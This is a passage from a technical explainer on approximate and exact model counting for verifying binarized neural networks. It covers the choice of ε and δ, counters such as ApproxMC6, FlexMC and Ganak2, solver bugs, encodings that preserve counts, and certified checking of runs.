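In the running example, a limit of 2^42 is four times the true count, so any ε up to 1 is small enough. With a limit of 2^41, or 2.2 trillion, the default ε = 0.8 is too large. A successful run could return 1.5 trillion, which would only show that the true count is at most 2.7 trillion. This limit needs an ε of at most 0.41.

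The standard threshold formula gives the price of a smaller ε:

threshold = 9.84 · (1 + ε / (1 + ε)) · (1 + 1/ε)².

The threshold is about 72 at ε = 0.8 (73 in the certified version, which adds one) and about 1,300 at ε = 0.1. Once ε is small, halving it roughly quadruples the threshold. The table applies the formula to different gaps between the limit and the true count.

| Limit ÷ true count | Largest suitable ε | Threshold |
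|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.16 | 35 |
| 4 | 1 | 59 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 148 |
| 1.5 | 0.22 | 346 |
| 1.2 | 0.095 | 1,409 |
| 1.1 | 0.049 | 4,755 |

Ranking two networks takes a smaller ε than checking one against a limit, because both counts can be wrong and the reported ratio has to exceed (1 + ε)². Baluta and colleagues' claim that their ARCH4 network favors women rests on a ratio of 1.74. That is too small at ε = 0.8, where the ratio has to exceed 3.24, but large enough at ε = 0.3, where it has to exceed 1.69. In their timing test on a smaller network, ε = 0.3 took two to four times as long as ε = 0.8, so checking this claim at ε = 0.3 might have been feasible.

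Other gaps are too narrow for approximate counting to be worthwhile. The same paper's robustness averages for ARCH1 and ARCH3 are 561 and 518, which differ by a factor of 1.083. Distinguishing them requires ε = 0.04 and a threshold of about 6,900. Only 5,051 images lie within two flips of an original, fewer than the threshold, so the counter would list every misclassified image and return an exact count.

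The true count is unknown before the run, and so is its distance from the limit. An analyst can therefore plan a series of runs, for example at ε = 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, and stop at the first one whose range is entirely on one side of the limit. If each run uses fresh constraints and a third of the acceptable total δ, the union bound covers the whole series, even though early results determine whether later runs happen.

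### Setting δ from the number of counts and the cost of an error

A failure probability of 0.2 may be acceptable if a wrong count only means that an engineer inspects the wrong network first. If the count is part of the case for releasing a system, a one-in-five chance of an error beyond the stated range is hard to defend, and 0.01 or 0.001 is more appropriate. When a conclusion depends on several counts, the failure probability allowed for the conclusion has to be divided among them.

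The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. These are the numbers that the failure bounds require at ε = 0.8, before and after ApproxMC6 introduced rounding in 2023:

| δ | Rounds before rounding | Rounds with rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 21 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 33 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 67 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 117 | 19 |

With rounding, cutting the bound on the failure probability, δ, by a factor of 200, from 0.2 to 0.001, takes only about six times as many rounds. Covering all 480 of NPAQ's robustness counts at once would require a δ of 0.00042, which needs only 21 rounds per count. Reducing δ therefore takes much less extra computation than reducing ε, and there is little reason to settle for a larger δ when an error would be serious.

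### Why the usual defaults are weak

The values ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2 come from researchers' habit of reusing earlier settings so that running times are comparable. Baluta and colleagues used them throughout, and Zhang and colleagues adopted them for their comparison because Baluta and colleagues had. Lei and colleagues tested their faster counter with two pairs, and took one of them, ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.001, from the experiments on ApproxMC6. None of these choices was based on a decision about a particular network.

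For a safety claim, the default ε matters less than the default δ. A violation rate a thousand times below the limit is still well below it after multiplying by 1.8. But a wider gap doesn't make up for a δ of 0.2, because the guarantee doesn't limit the error of a failed run.

A safety claim is wrong only if the count is too low, but the guarantee covers errors in both directions. With ApproxMC6 at the default settings, the probability of a count that is too low is at most 0.066, a third of δ. Choosing a smaller δ is simpler than using this figure, because the figure depends on the failure bounds and number of rounds in that version, and anyone who uses it should state both.

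### How rounding reduced the number of rounds

ApproxMC6 needs fewer rounds because it replaces the single bound of 0.36 on the probability that a round fails with separate, smaller bounds on the probabilities that its estimate is too low or too high.

Raising small cell counts to about 35 makes low estimates rarer. In the running example, a round that stops at 35 constraints can no longer produce an estimate that is too low, even if the cell is empty.

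Low estimates can then result only from stopping at fewer constraints. The probabilities of those events are at most 0.016, 0.048 and 0.092, which add up to 0.157. The probability of a high estimate is at most 0.169. With three rounds, the median is too low with probability at most 3 × 0.157² × 0.843 + 0.157³ = 0.066 and too high with probability at most 0.076. The total of 0.142 is below 0.2, so three rounds are enough, instead of the earlier nine.

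This works fully only when (1 + ε)² is at least 2, which means ε must be at least about 0.414. Below that, any rounding value high enough to prevent every low estimate also causes some high ones. ApproxMC6's bound for low estimates then rises to 0.262, and the number of rounds at δ = 0.001 rises from 19 to 37. Raising ε from 0.4 to 0.42 therefore cuts the work roughly in half with almost no loss of precision.

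### Better parameters in 2025

According to Lei and colleagues, the standard threshold formula simplifies the correctness proof but doesn't minimize the running time. The average number of solutions per cell must grow in proportion to (1 + 1/ε)² to keep the error within the tolerance. The constant 9.84 makes the main failure bounds the same for every ε. The remaining factor, 1 + ε / (1 + ε), leaves room for a cell with somewhat more solutions than average.

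Lei and colleagues rewrote the proof with symbols in place of the fixed numbers and worked out which combinations keep it valid. Their program, FlexMC, searches those combinations for the smallest product of threshold and rounds, which takes less than a second. The results at δ = 0.001 were:

| ε | ApproxMC6: threshold × rounds | FlexMC: threshold × rounds | Measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 72 × 19 = 1,368 | 52 × 13 = 676 | 1.65 |
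| 0.4 | 155 × 37 = 5,735 | 163 × 13 = 2,119 | 2.46 |

At ε = 0.4, FlexMC lists slightly more solutions per cell but needs only about a third of the rounds. The measured speed-ups are 80% to 90% of the speed-ups calculated by multiplying solutions per cell by rounds, so a user can estimate the relative running times of two settings from this product before starting a run. The (ε, δ) guarantee is unchanged.

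### When the order of magnitude is enough

ApproxMC7 reduces the threshold to one, so it only has to check whether a cell contains any solution, which takes one solver call. Each round finds the largest number of constraints, m, that still leaves a solution, and estimates the count as 2^m times a constant that depends on ε.

An estimate this crude is often wrong by a factor of two. Pote and colleagues prove that a round is too low with probability at most 1/β, and too high with at most the same probability, where

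β = (1 + √(1 + 2(1 + ε)²)) / 2.

Taking the median reduces the failure probability only if each of these bounds is below one half. At ε = 1, β is 2 and the bound is one half, so the method requires ε above 1. It takes a great many rounds when ε is just above 1. At δ = 0.2, it takes 25 rounds for ε = 2 and one for ε = 13.

Pote and colleagues ran their tests at ε = 13, which allows an estimate to be up to 14 times too high or too low. For one formula with about 13,000 variables, ApproxMC made 336 solver calls and ApproxMC7 made 17. The 2,247 test formulas included some of NPAQ's. ApproxMC7 finished one trojan formula in 33 seconds, while ApproxMC6 did not finish it in 100 seconds.

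In the running example, a successful run at ε = 13 returns a number between about 79 billion and 15 trillion. Even the highest result would prove that the violation fraction is below one in a trillion, which may be enough to meet a requirement. ApproxMC7 still reports zero exactly, but it only estimates the other small counts that a counter with the usual threshold would return exactly.

### NPAQ's test of different settings

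Baluta and colleagues measured the effect of both parameters on three fairness formulas for their ARCH2 network. The formulas count the record pairs for which a change of marital status, race or gender raises the predicted income. These are the running times in hours:

| Setting | Marital status | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.8, δ = 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| ε = 0.3, δ = 0.2 | 1.35 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
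| ε = 0.1, δ = 0.2 | 8.79 | 3.10 | 3.23 |
| ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 | 22.48 | 8.21 | 8.22 |
| ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01 | over 24 | 14.68 | 15.48 |

Lowering ε from 0.8 to 0.1 made runs take 26, 11 and 12 times as long, or about 16 times on average. The threshold is 18 times as high at ε = 0.1, so each cell can need 18 times as many solver calls, although the paper attributes the number of calls to δ alone. Lowering δ from 0.2 to 0.01 made the race and gender runs take almost five times as long. At that rate, the marital-status run that hit the 24-hour limit would have needed about 42 hours.

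The counts differed by at most about 10% between any two values of ε, with the largest difference for gender. The counts at ε = 0.8 were 3%, 5% and 9% higher than those at 0.1. Baluta and colleagues conclude that a smaller ε makes little difference to precision on these formulas.

That is a fair description of the estimates, but the smaller ε made the guarantee much tighter. For gender, the run at ε = 0.8 alone leaves a range from 44% below the estimate to 80% above it. If the slower run at ε = 0.1 succeeded, the true count is within a factor of 1.1 of its result, so the estimate at ε = 0.8 was off by a factor of at most 1.2.

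### Observed errors are smaller than guaranteed ones

In tests against exact counts, approximate counters are usually much more accurate than their guarantees require. At ε = 0.8, the average error was about 0.1 for ApproxMC6 and 0.027 for FlexMC. ApproxMC7 was typically off by a factor of 2.6 when its guarantee allowed a factor of 14, and 40 of its 698 estimates (6%) fell outside the guaranteed range at δ = 0.2. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of NPAQ with BDD4BNN is the exception, though the two tools may have counted different things.

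Such results don't support reporting a count at ε = 0.8 as "accurate to about 3%" for a new network. We can measure the error only on formulas that an exact counter also finishes. The 698 formulas in Pote and colleagues' comparison are less than a third of their test set. An analyst who needs an approximate count often has a formula more like the rest of the test set.

FlexMC's average error of 0.027 comes from runs at δ = 0.001, each of which takes the median of 13 rounds. A run at δ = 0.2 takes the median of fewer rounds, so its estimate will usually vary more. The count is exact for a formula with fewer solutions than the threshold, so any such formulas in a test set lower the average error.

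An average can also hide the rare, very poor draws of constraints that *Algebraic Diversity of Switching Functions* found for benchmark circuits. How often they occur depends on how the solutions are arranged, which nobody knows for a new network before counting. The formulas in a test set are not a random sample from a population that includes the new formula, so no statistical rule extends their average error to it.

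Anyone who needs a narrower range than the chosen ε allows has to run the counter with a smaller ε or count exactly.

### When to try an exact counter first

An exact count has no ε, and its running time doesn't depend on how narrow the gap is. Exact counting is therefore most attractive at an ε of 0.1 or below, where approximate counting is slowest. It is also the natural choice when the allowed set is small enough to run the network on every member.

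Decision diagrams make exact counting possible for some sets that are too large to enumerate. For a digit classifier with 784 input pixels, Zhang and colleagues' BDD4BNN took four minutes on average to build the diagrams covering all of the about 3 × 10^14 images within six pixel flips of an original. On four classifiers with up to four flips, it was between 5 and 1,340 times as fast as NPAQ, and its advantage was smallest at four flips.

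BDD4BNN is much less suited to the running example, which allows all 2^100 inputs. Over the full input space, it took three hours on a network with 36 input bits and didn't finish within eight hours on one with 64 input bits and only ten hidden neurons.

General-purpose exact counters work on the same clauses as ApproxMC. They fix variables one at a time, split the formula into parts that share no variables, and multiply the counts of the parts. Ganak2, a probabilistic exact counter, saves memory by storing short hash values in place of the parts it has already counted. Its answer is exact unless two different parts get the same hash value, so it has a small δ but no ε.

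*Engineering an Efficient Probabilistic Exact Model Counter* (Soos and Meel, 2025) tested Ganak2 on 1,600 formulas from past counting competitions. Ganak2 finished 1,121 of them within an hour each, while the best earlier counter finished 1,032. Neural networks may be harder, because each neuron usually depends on many inputs and the formula rarely splits into separate parts. Even so, an exact counter solved 424 of Yang and colleagues' 960 robustness questions, so it is reasonable to try exact counting for an hour before starting an approximate run that could take a day.

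If Ganak2 times out, the analyst can still use an approximate counter with its full guarantee, because the failed run gives no information about that counter's random constraints. If Ganak2 finishes, the union bound includes its δ along with those of any other counts that the conclusion depends on.

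## What the guarantee assumes about the solver

The (ε, δ) guarantee assumes that the counter's solver never makes a mistake. Tan and Yang's theorem assumes that the solution count for each cell is correct. The failure probability δ covers only an unlucky draw of XOR constraints, so runs at δ = 0.001 with a faulty solver may be wrong far more often than once in a thousand.

Yang and colleagues note that entrants in the annual neural network verification competitions have repeatedly given incorrect answers. Programs built to catch mistakes can also make them. In *count-catcher*, Fichte and Szeider (2026) tested a program that checks exact counts using a certificate, a record of the counter's work. The program reported a wrong count for 7 of 91 certificates.

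### False solutions and missing solutions

A solver either returns an input that satisfies the current formula or reports that no such input is left. A returned input is easy to check by putting its values into the formula and seeing whether every condition holds. An unchecked false solution, or the same input listed twice, would make the cell's count too high.

A false report that nothing is left is much harder to notice. In the running example, a cell with 34 constraints contains 2^66 inputs, and disproving the report means finding a violating input that the solver missed. The size of the resulting error depends on when the mistake happens:

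| Constraints at the time of the false report | Violating inputs in the cell | Found before the report | Resulting estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, first search | 2^40 | 0 | 0 |
| None, later in the first listing | 2^40 | 10 | 10 |
| 16 | about 16.8 million | 10 | 655,360 |
| 33 | about 128 | 60 | 515 billion |
| 34 | about 64 | 30 | 515 billion |

With 16 constraints, the counter finds fewer than 73 solutions, so it takes 16 as the upper limit on the number of constraints it needs. It then tests 12, 14 and 15 constraints, gets correct answers, and settles on 16. The estimate for that round is 1.7 million times too low.

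A mistake in the first listing is even more dangerous. The listing happens only once, before the rounds begin, so there is no median to correct the mistake, and the counter returns 0 or 10 as an exact count.

When the analyst is counting unsafe inputs, missing solutions usually make a network look safer than it is. They can occasionally raise a round's estimate, if they make the search stop one constraint early and the next cell would have been unusually empty. Even then, the estimate is lower than a complete list of solutions in the cell where the search stopped would have given. When the analyst is counting safe inputs, missing solutions understate safety, which is the more cautious error.

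A solver that times out has neither found a solution nor shown that none remain. A counter that treated a timeout as "no solutions left" would underestimate the count in the same way.

### Why more rounds do not help

*Algebraic Diversity of Switching Functions* explains that the median protects against an unlucky set of constraints because each round has its own set. But all the rounds use the same solver, so a bug in it can affect every round.

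Suppose a bug makes 60% of rounds come out too low. The median of nine rounds is then too low 73% of the time, and the median of 99 rounds about 98% of the time. Lowering δ adds rounds, which makes the wrong result more likely. The estimates may also agree closely, and someone reading the log could mistake that for accuracy.

A rarer bug can also weaken the guarantee. If it spoiled another 10% of rounds, each independently of the others, the upper limit on the probability of failure would rise from 36% to 46% for a single round and from 19% to 40% for the median of nine.

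Running a different program on the same formula is a better test than adding rounds. Fichte and Szeider used the counter d4 to compute four exact counts that they believed were new, and the counters ganak and SharpSAT-TD gave the same four numbers. Agreement is good evidence against a solver bug, but all three programs would give the same wrong answer if the formula were wrong.

### Encodings that preserve the count

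Baluta and colleagues introduced a requirement called equi-witnessability for formulas that contain helper variables. It has two parts:

- For every input that meets the original condition, some choice of helper variables satisfies the encoded formula.
- Every solution of the encoded formula has input bits that meet the original condition.

If the first part fails, the encoding loses violating inputs and the count is too low. If the second fails, the count includes inputs that are not violations. Baluta and colleagues prove that when both parts hold, the projected count equals the original count.

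SAT solving often needs only a weaker property, equisatisfiability, which requires the encoded formula to have a solution exactly when the original has one. An encoding that kept only one of a trillion violating inputs would meet this requirement, so a yes-or-no verifier could use it, but it could not be used to count the violating inputs.

Baluta and colleagues encode each part of the network separately and join the results. They prove that this preserves the count if the parts share no helper variables. Suppose two parts share a helper h by mistake, so that one contains the condition x₁ = h and the other contains x₂ = h. Either condition alone allows all four settings of x₁ and x₂, because h can take whichever value fits. Together they force x₁ to equal x₂, so only two of the four settings remain.

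A small mistake in the formula can change the count even when it would not affect a proof that no violation exists. Fichte and Szeider point out that adding a clause or a variable leaves an unsatisfiable formula unsatisfiable but can change a count. Mistakes in the list of input bits can also change the count. The count is half what it should be if the list omits a pixel that the network ignores, and it doubles if the list includes a helper variable that can take either value in every solution. Either mistake produces an error larger than the factor of 1.8 allowed at ε = 0.8.

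### Rounded constants and the deployed network

Rounding a neuron's threshold up to a whole number doesn't change its outputs, but a floating-point error in calculating the threshold can make it round up to the wrong number. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) × 10 gives 3.0000000000000004, which rounds up to 4 instead of 3. If such an error raises the threshold of a three-input neuron from 2 to 3, the neuron outputs 1 for only one of the eight input patterns instead of four.

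Batch normalization also multiplies by a scaling parameter that may be negative. Dividing by a negative number reverses the inequality, so an encoder that ignored this would invert the neuron's output.

Exact arithmetic avoids rounding errors in the encoding, but the deployed program may still make them. If it computes batch normalization in floating point, it may give a total near zero the wrong sign. The formula must reproduce these errors, or the count will describe a slightly different network. The formula must also match how the program handles ties between two output labels and any step that shrinks or converts an image before the network receives it.

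An engineer can run the violating inputs that the counter lists through the deployed network. If any of them is not a violation, the second part of equi-witnessability fails. To test the first part, the engineer can take inputs that the network is known to get wrong, fix their bits in the formula, and use the solver to check whether a solution exists.

Comparing the formula and the network on random inputs is less useful when violations are rare. By the rule of three, 3,000 comparisons without a disagreement only limit disagreements to about 0.1% of inputs. The formula could miss every violation in the running example and still pass this test. A proof that the encoding is correct would rule out such errors.

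### Fair random bits

The theorem requires every random bit to be 1 with probability exactly one half, independently of the others. If the bits depart even slightly from this, the proof no longer applies, though the estimate may change little. In the running example, if each bit were 1 with probability 0.49, the variance of a cell's count would rise by less than one part in ten million.

Bits that depend on one another could cause much larger errors. If a faulty generator repeated a constraint, each repeat would remove no solutions, but the counter would still double its estimate to account for it.

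### Checking a run

*Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* gives a machine-checked proof that the algorithm is correct and uses a program to check each run. The checker requires evidence for the results of the counter and its solver, so neither has to be free of bugs.

*Theory CertCheck*, a part of Tan and Yang's formal proof, defines the check. A certificate contains the solutions from the first listing. If there are 73 or more, it also contains a number of constraints, m, for each round and two lists of solutions, one for m − 1 constraints and one for m. The checker rebuilds the constraints from the random bits and examines each list:

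1. Every listed solution must satisfy the formula and the constraints.
2. No two solutions may have the same input bits.
3. If the list is shorter than the threshold, a proof must show that no other solution exists.

At ε = 0.8, the list for m − 1 must have at least 73 solutions, and the list for m must have fewer. The checker then multiplies the length of the second list by 2^m and takes the median of the results over the rounds.

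The checker can ignore everything else that happened during the search. Adding a constraint never adds solutions, so if m − 1 constraints leave at least 73 solutions, any smaller number of constraints does too. A solver mistake at another value of m doesn't affect the result unless it leads the counter to the wrong m, and then the check fails. In the example with 16 constraints, the certificate would present a list of ten solutions as complete. There is no valid proof that the list is complete, because the cell contains millions more solutions, so the checker returns an error and identifies the round.

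For the running example, the checker has to evaluate about 1,300 solutions and verify nine proofs, one for each round. The lists for m − 1 constraints need no proof because they only have to be long enough.

### Proving that nothing is left

A proof that a formula has no solution is a series of small steps, each of which a simple program can check. The following conditions come from an example by Yang and colleagues:

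- x₁ is 1 or x₂ is 0.
- A neuron outputs x₄ = 1 exactly when at least two of x₁, ¬x₂ and x₃ are 1.
- x₄ is 0.
- An odd number of x₁, ¬x₂ and ¬x₃ are 1.

The neuron's output is 0, so at most one of x₁, ¬x₂ and x₃ is 1. The first condition requires x₁ or ¬x₂ to be 1, so exactly one of them is, and x₃ must be 0. Then ¬x₃ is 1, so exactly two of x₁, ¬x₂ and ¬x₃ are 1. The last condition requires an odd number of them to be 1, so it fails and the formula has no solution.

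For a real cell, the checking procedure adds a clause to exclude each listed solution, then runs the solver again and has it record its proof. A second program fills in missing details, and a third, cake_xlrup, verifies the result. Only cake_xlrup has to be correct, and it has been proved correct down to its machine code.

*Theory CertCheck* assumes, but does not prove, that whenever this last program accepts a proof, the formula has no solution. This replaces the original assumption about a large, heavily optimized solver with one about a much smaller program that has its own proof.

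### What certification uncovered

*Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* reports a bug in the solver's handling of XOR constraints, which are central to the counting method. It also reports slightly biased random bits and an infinite loop that occurred with some seeds. The formal proof revealed that the mathematics was missing the condition that ε must be at most 1.

Slightly biased bits are much harder to notice than an infinite loop, because the counter still returns plausible numbers and the errors could be too small to show up in a comparison with exact counts.

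In tests of the certified version, the counter produced 1,202 certificates, and the checker verified 1,018 of them (84.7%). The checker ran out of time on 46 and out of memory on the other 138. It rejected none because of a mistake. The 184 unverified counts may well be correct, but relying on them still requires trusting the solver.

### Certificates for binarized networks

This approach worked poorly for BNNs at first. Yang and colleagues explain that a neuron with n inputs needs helper variables and clauses in proportion to n, so a network with a few hundred neurons can require millions. A certificate has to record the value of every variable in every listed solution, including the helpers, so the files become huge and checking them takes a lot of time and memory.

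Yang and colleagues therefore gave the solver, the proof format and the checker direct support for neurons. A neuron becomes a single condition of the form "at least k of these hold", with no helper variables. They compared the two approaches on their 960 robustness questions at ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, with limits of 5,000 seconds and 16 GB of memory for each tool:

| Encoding | Counts finished with a certificate | Counts fully certified |
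|---|---|---|
| Clauses | 663 | 41 |
| Direct neuron conditions | 832 | 827 |

Checking was the main obstacle for the clause encoding, which lost 622 finished counts at that stage, while the direct version lost five. On the questions both approaches certified, the direct version was 218 times as fast on average, including checking time.

Even with direct support, certification reduced the number of questions the counter answered from 868 to 832. Yang and colleagues also had to turn off some of the solver's shortcuts because the proof format couldn't express them. One such shortcut replaces a variable in a neuron condition with another that always has the same value.

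In a separate test with a 500-second limit, they certified the answers to 124 of the 125 questions with no violating input. For these networks, a reported zero no longer depends on the solver being right. Another solver, RoundingSat, answered 123 of the same questions, but its proof checker verified only 67 of those answers in time.

The work exposed another solver bug. The solver counts how many of each neuron's conditions are true and how many are undecided. When the neuron's output is 0, the solver reverses the conditions. For example, "fewer than two of these three hold" becomes "at least two of the three opposites hold". The code reversed the conditions but did not update the records that determined which count to change.

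Suppose two of the three opposites are true, which meets the requirement. A solver that recorded those two as false would conclude that at most one opposite could be true and reject a valid solution. This is how a solver can report that no violating inputs are left when some remain. Yang and colleagues report that they found the bug when they ran their benchmarks through the certification process, and that conventional testing would have had difficulty finding it.

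### When some runs return no count

The theorem in *Theory CertCheck* limits the probability of one particular event:

Pr[ the checker accepts the run and the count is out of range ] ≤ δ.

Runs that end in an error or a timeout are not part of this event, but they do count toward the total. Someone who has received a count needs a different probability, the chance that it is out of range given that the checker accepted it. Dividing by the chance of acceptance gives

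Pr[ out of range, given acceptance ] ≤ δ / Pr[ acceptance ].

At δ = 0.2, the limit is 0.25 if 80% of runs return an accepted count and 0.4 if 50% do. If only 20% do, the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing.

A counter designed to mislead could reach this limit. The theorem allows the program to read the random bits before it writes a certificate, so it could withhold the certificate whenever the count would be in range. If 20% of the random strings give a count outside the range, the program would return a count 20% of the time, and every one would be wrong, without violating the theorem.

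An honest counter with a time limit might have a milder form of this problem. Cells with more solutions can take longer to list, so the limit might cut off more high estimates than low ones, and the counts that finished would tend to be too low. Neither certification study measures whether this happens.

The chance of acceptance is defined for a single formula, over the solver's random bits. Yang and colleagues certified 86% of their questions, but that is a share of different formulas, not the chance for any one of them. The certified formulas might finish with every seed and the rest with none. To estimate the chance for one formula, an analyst has to run the solver on it with several seeds and record how many runs finish.

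In Baluta and colleagues' robustness experiment, 17 of 30 runs on the network ARCH4 with five flipped pixels timed out. If each of those formulas had a 13 in 30 chance of finishing, the failure probability of a returned count could be as high as 0.2 / 0.433 = 0.46, more than twice the stated δ of 0.2.

The same limit applies to an analyst who keeps trying new seeds until a run finishes. A smaller δ can make up for the failed runs. If about half of the runs finish and the analyst wants at most a 5% chance that a returned count is out of range, δ should be 0.025. But a smaller δ also adds rounds, which may cause more runs to time out, so a longer time limit is sometimes better.

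If the checker accepts on every string of random bits, the division changes nothing and the usual guarantee applies in full. *Theory CertCheck* proves this as a separate theorem. Exact counts below the threshold are also unaffected.

### What remains trusted

A certified count still depends on several things that the checker can't verify for itself:

| Trusted part | Possible failure | How to reduce the risk |
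|---|---|---|
| Random bits | They are biased, or someone chose the formula after seeing them | Use a reliable source and draw the bits last |
| Specification | The formula describes another network or property | Prove the encoding correct and test it against the deployed network |
| Preprocessing | A program that simplifies the formula changes its count | Count the original formula |
| Proof tools | The proof assistant, compiler or proof checker has a bug | Use tools with small, well-tested cores |
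| Hardware | A memory or processor fault changes the result | Repeat the check on another machine |

Tan and Yang describe their checker as valid "assuming access to trusted randomness". *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* does not cover preprocessing. Yang and colleagues turned off the preprocessor Arjun for their counts because it performed poorly on BNN formulas. As a result, their counts also don't depend on Arjun being correct.

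The proof tools deserve some scrutiny because people may call a checker verified when part of its proof is missing. The program that reported wrong counts for 7 of 91 certificates had no correctness proof, and Fichte and Szeider fixed it by changing one line. Its verified counterpart had a proof, but the proof depended on two unproved lemmas in a software library. Fichte and Szeider supplied direct proofs and found that the program needed no change.

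Their own tool, count-catcher, also deals with the specification. It turns an exact count into a theorem in Lean, a proof assistant like Isabelle. The user proves an encoding lemma, which says that each object of interest corresponds to exactly one solution of the formula. The final theorem is then about the objects themselves, and a mistake in the encoding would make the proof fail. For one family of objects, the encoder and its lemma took 499 lines of Lean.

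A similar lemma for BNNs would connect a count directly to the network's weights and the property. Count-catcher does not fully solve the problem for NPAQ's formulas, because it counts settings of all the variables, not just the input bits, and requires an exact count. It produced theorems for 96 of 180 formulas from a 2022 counting competition, and nearly all the others failed because the counter or the certificate generator did not finish.

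Even a proof that the encoding is correct would not show that the deployed device uses the weights in the theorem. Recording a cryptographic hash of the weight file with the certificate lets a reader check that both sets of weights come from the same file.
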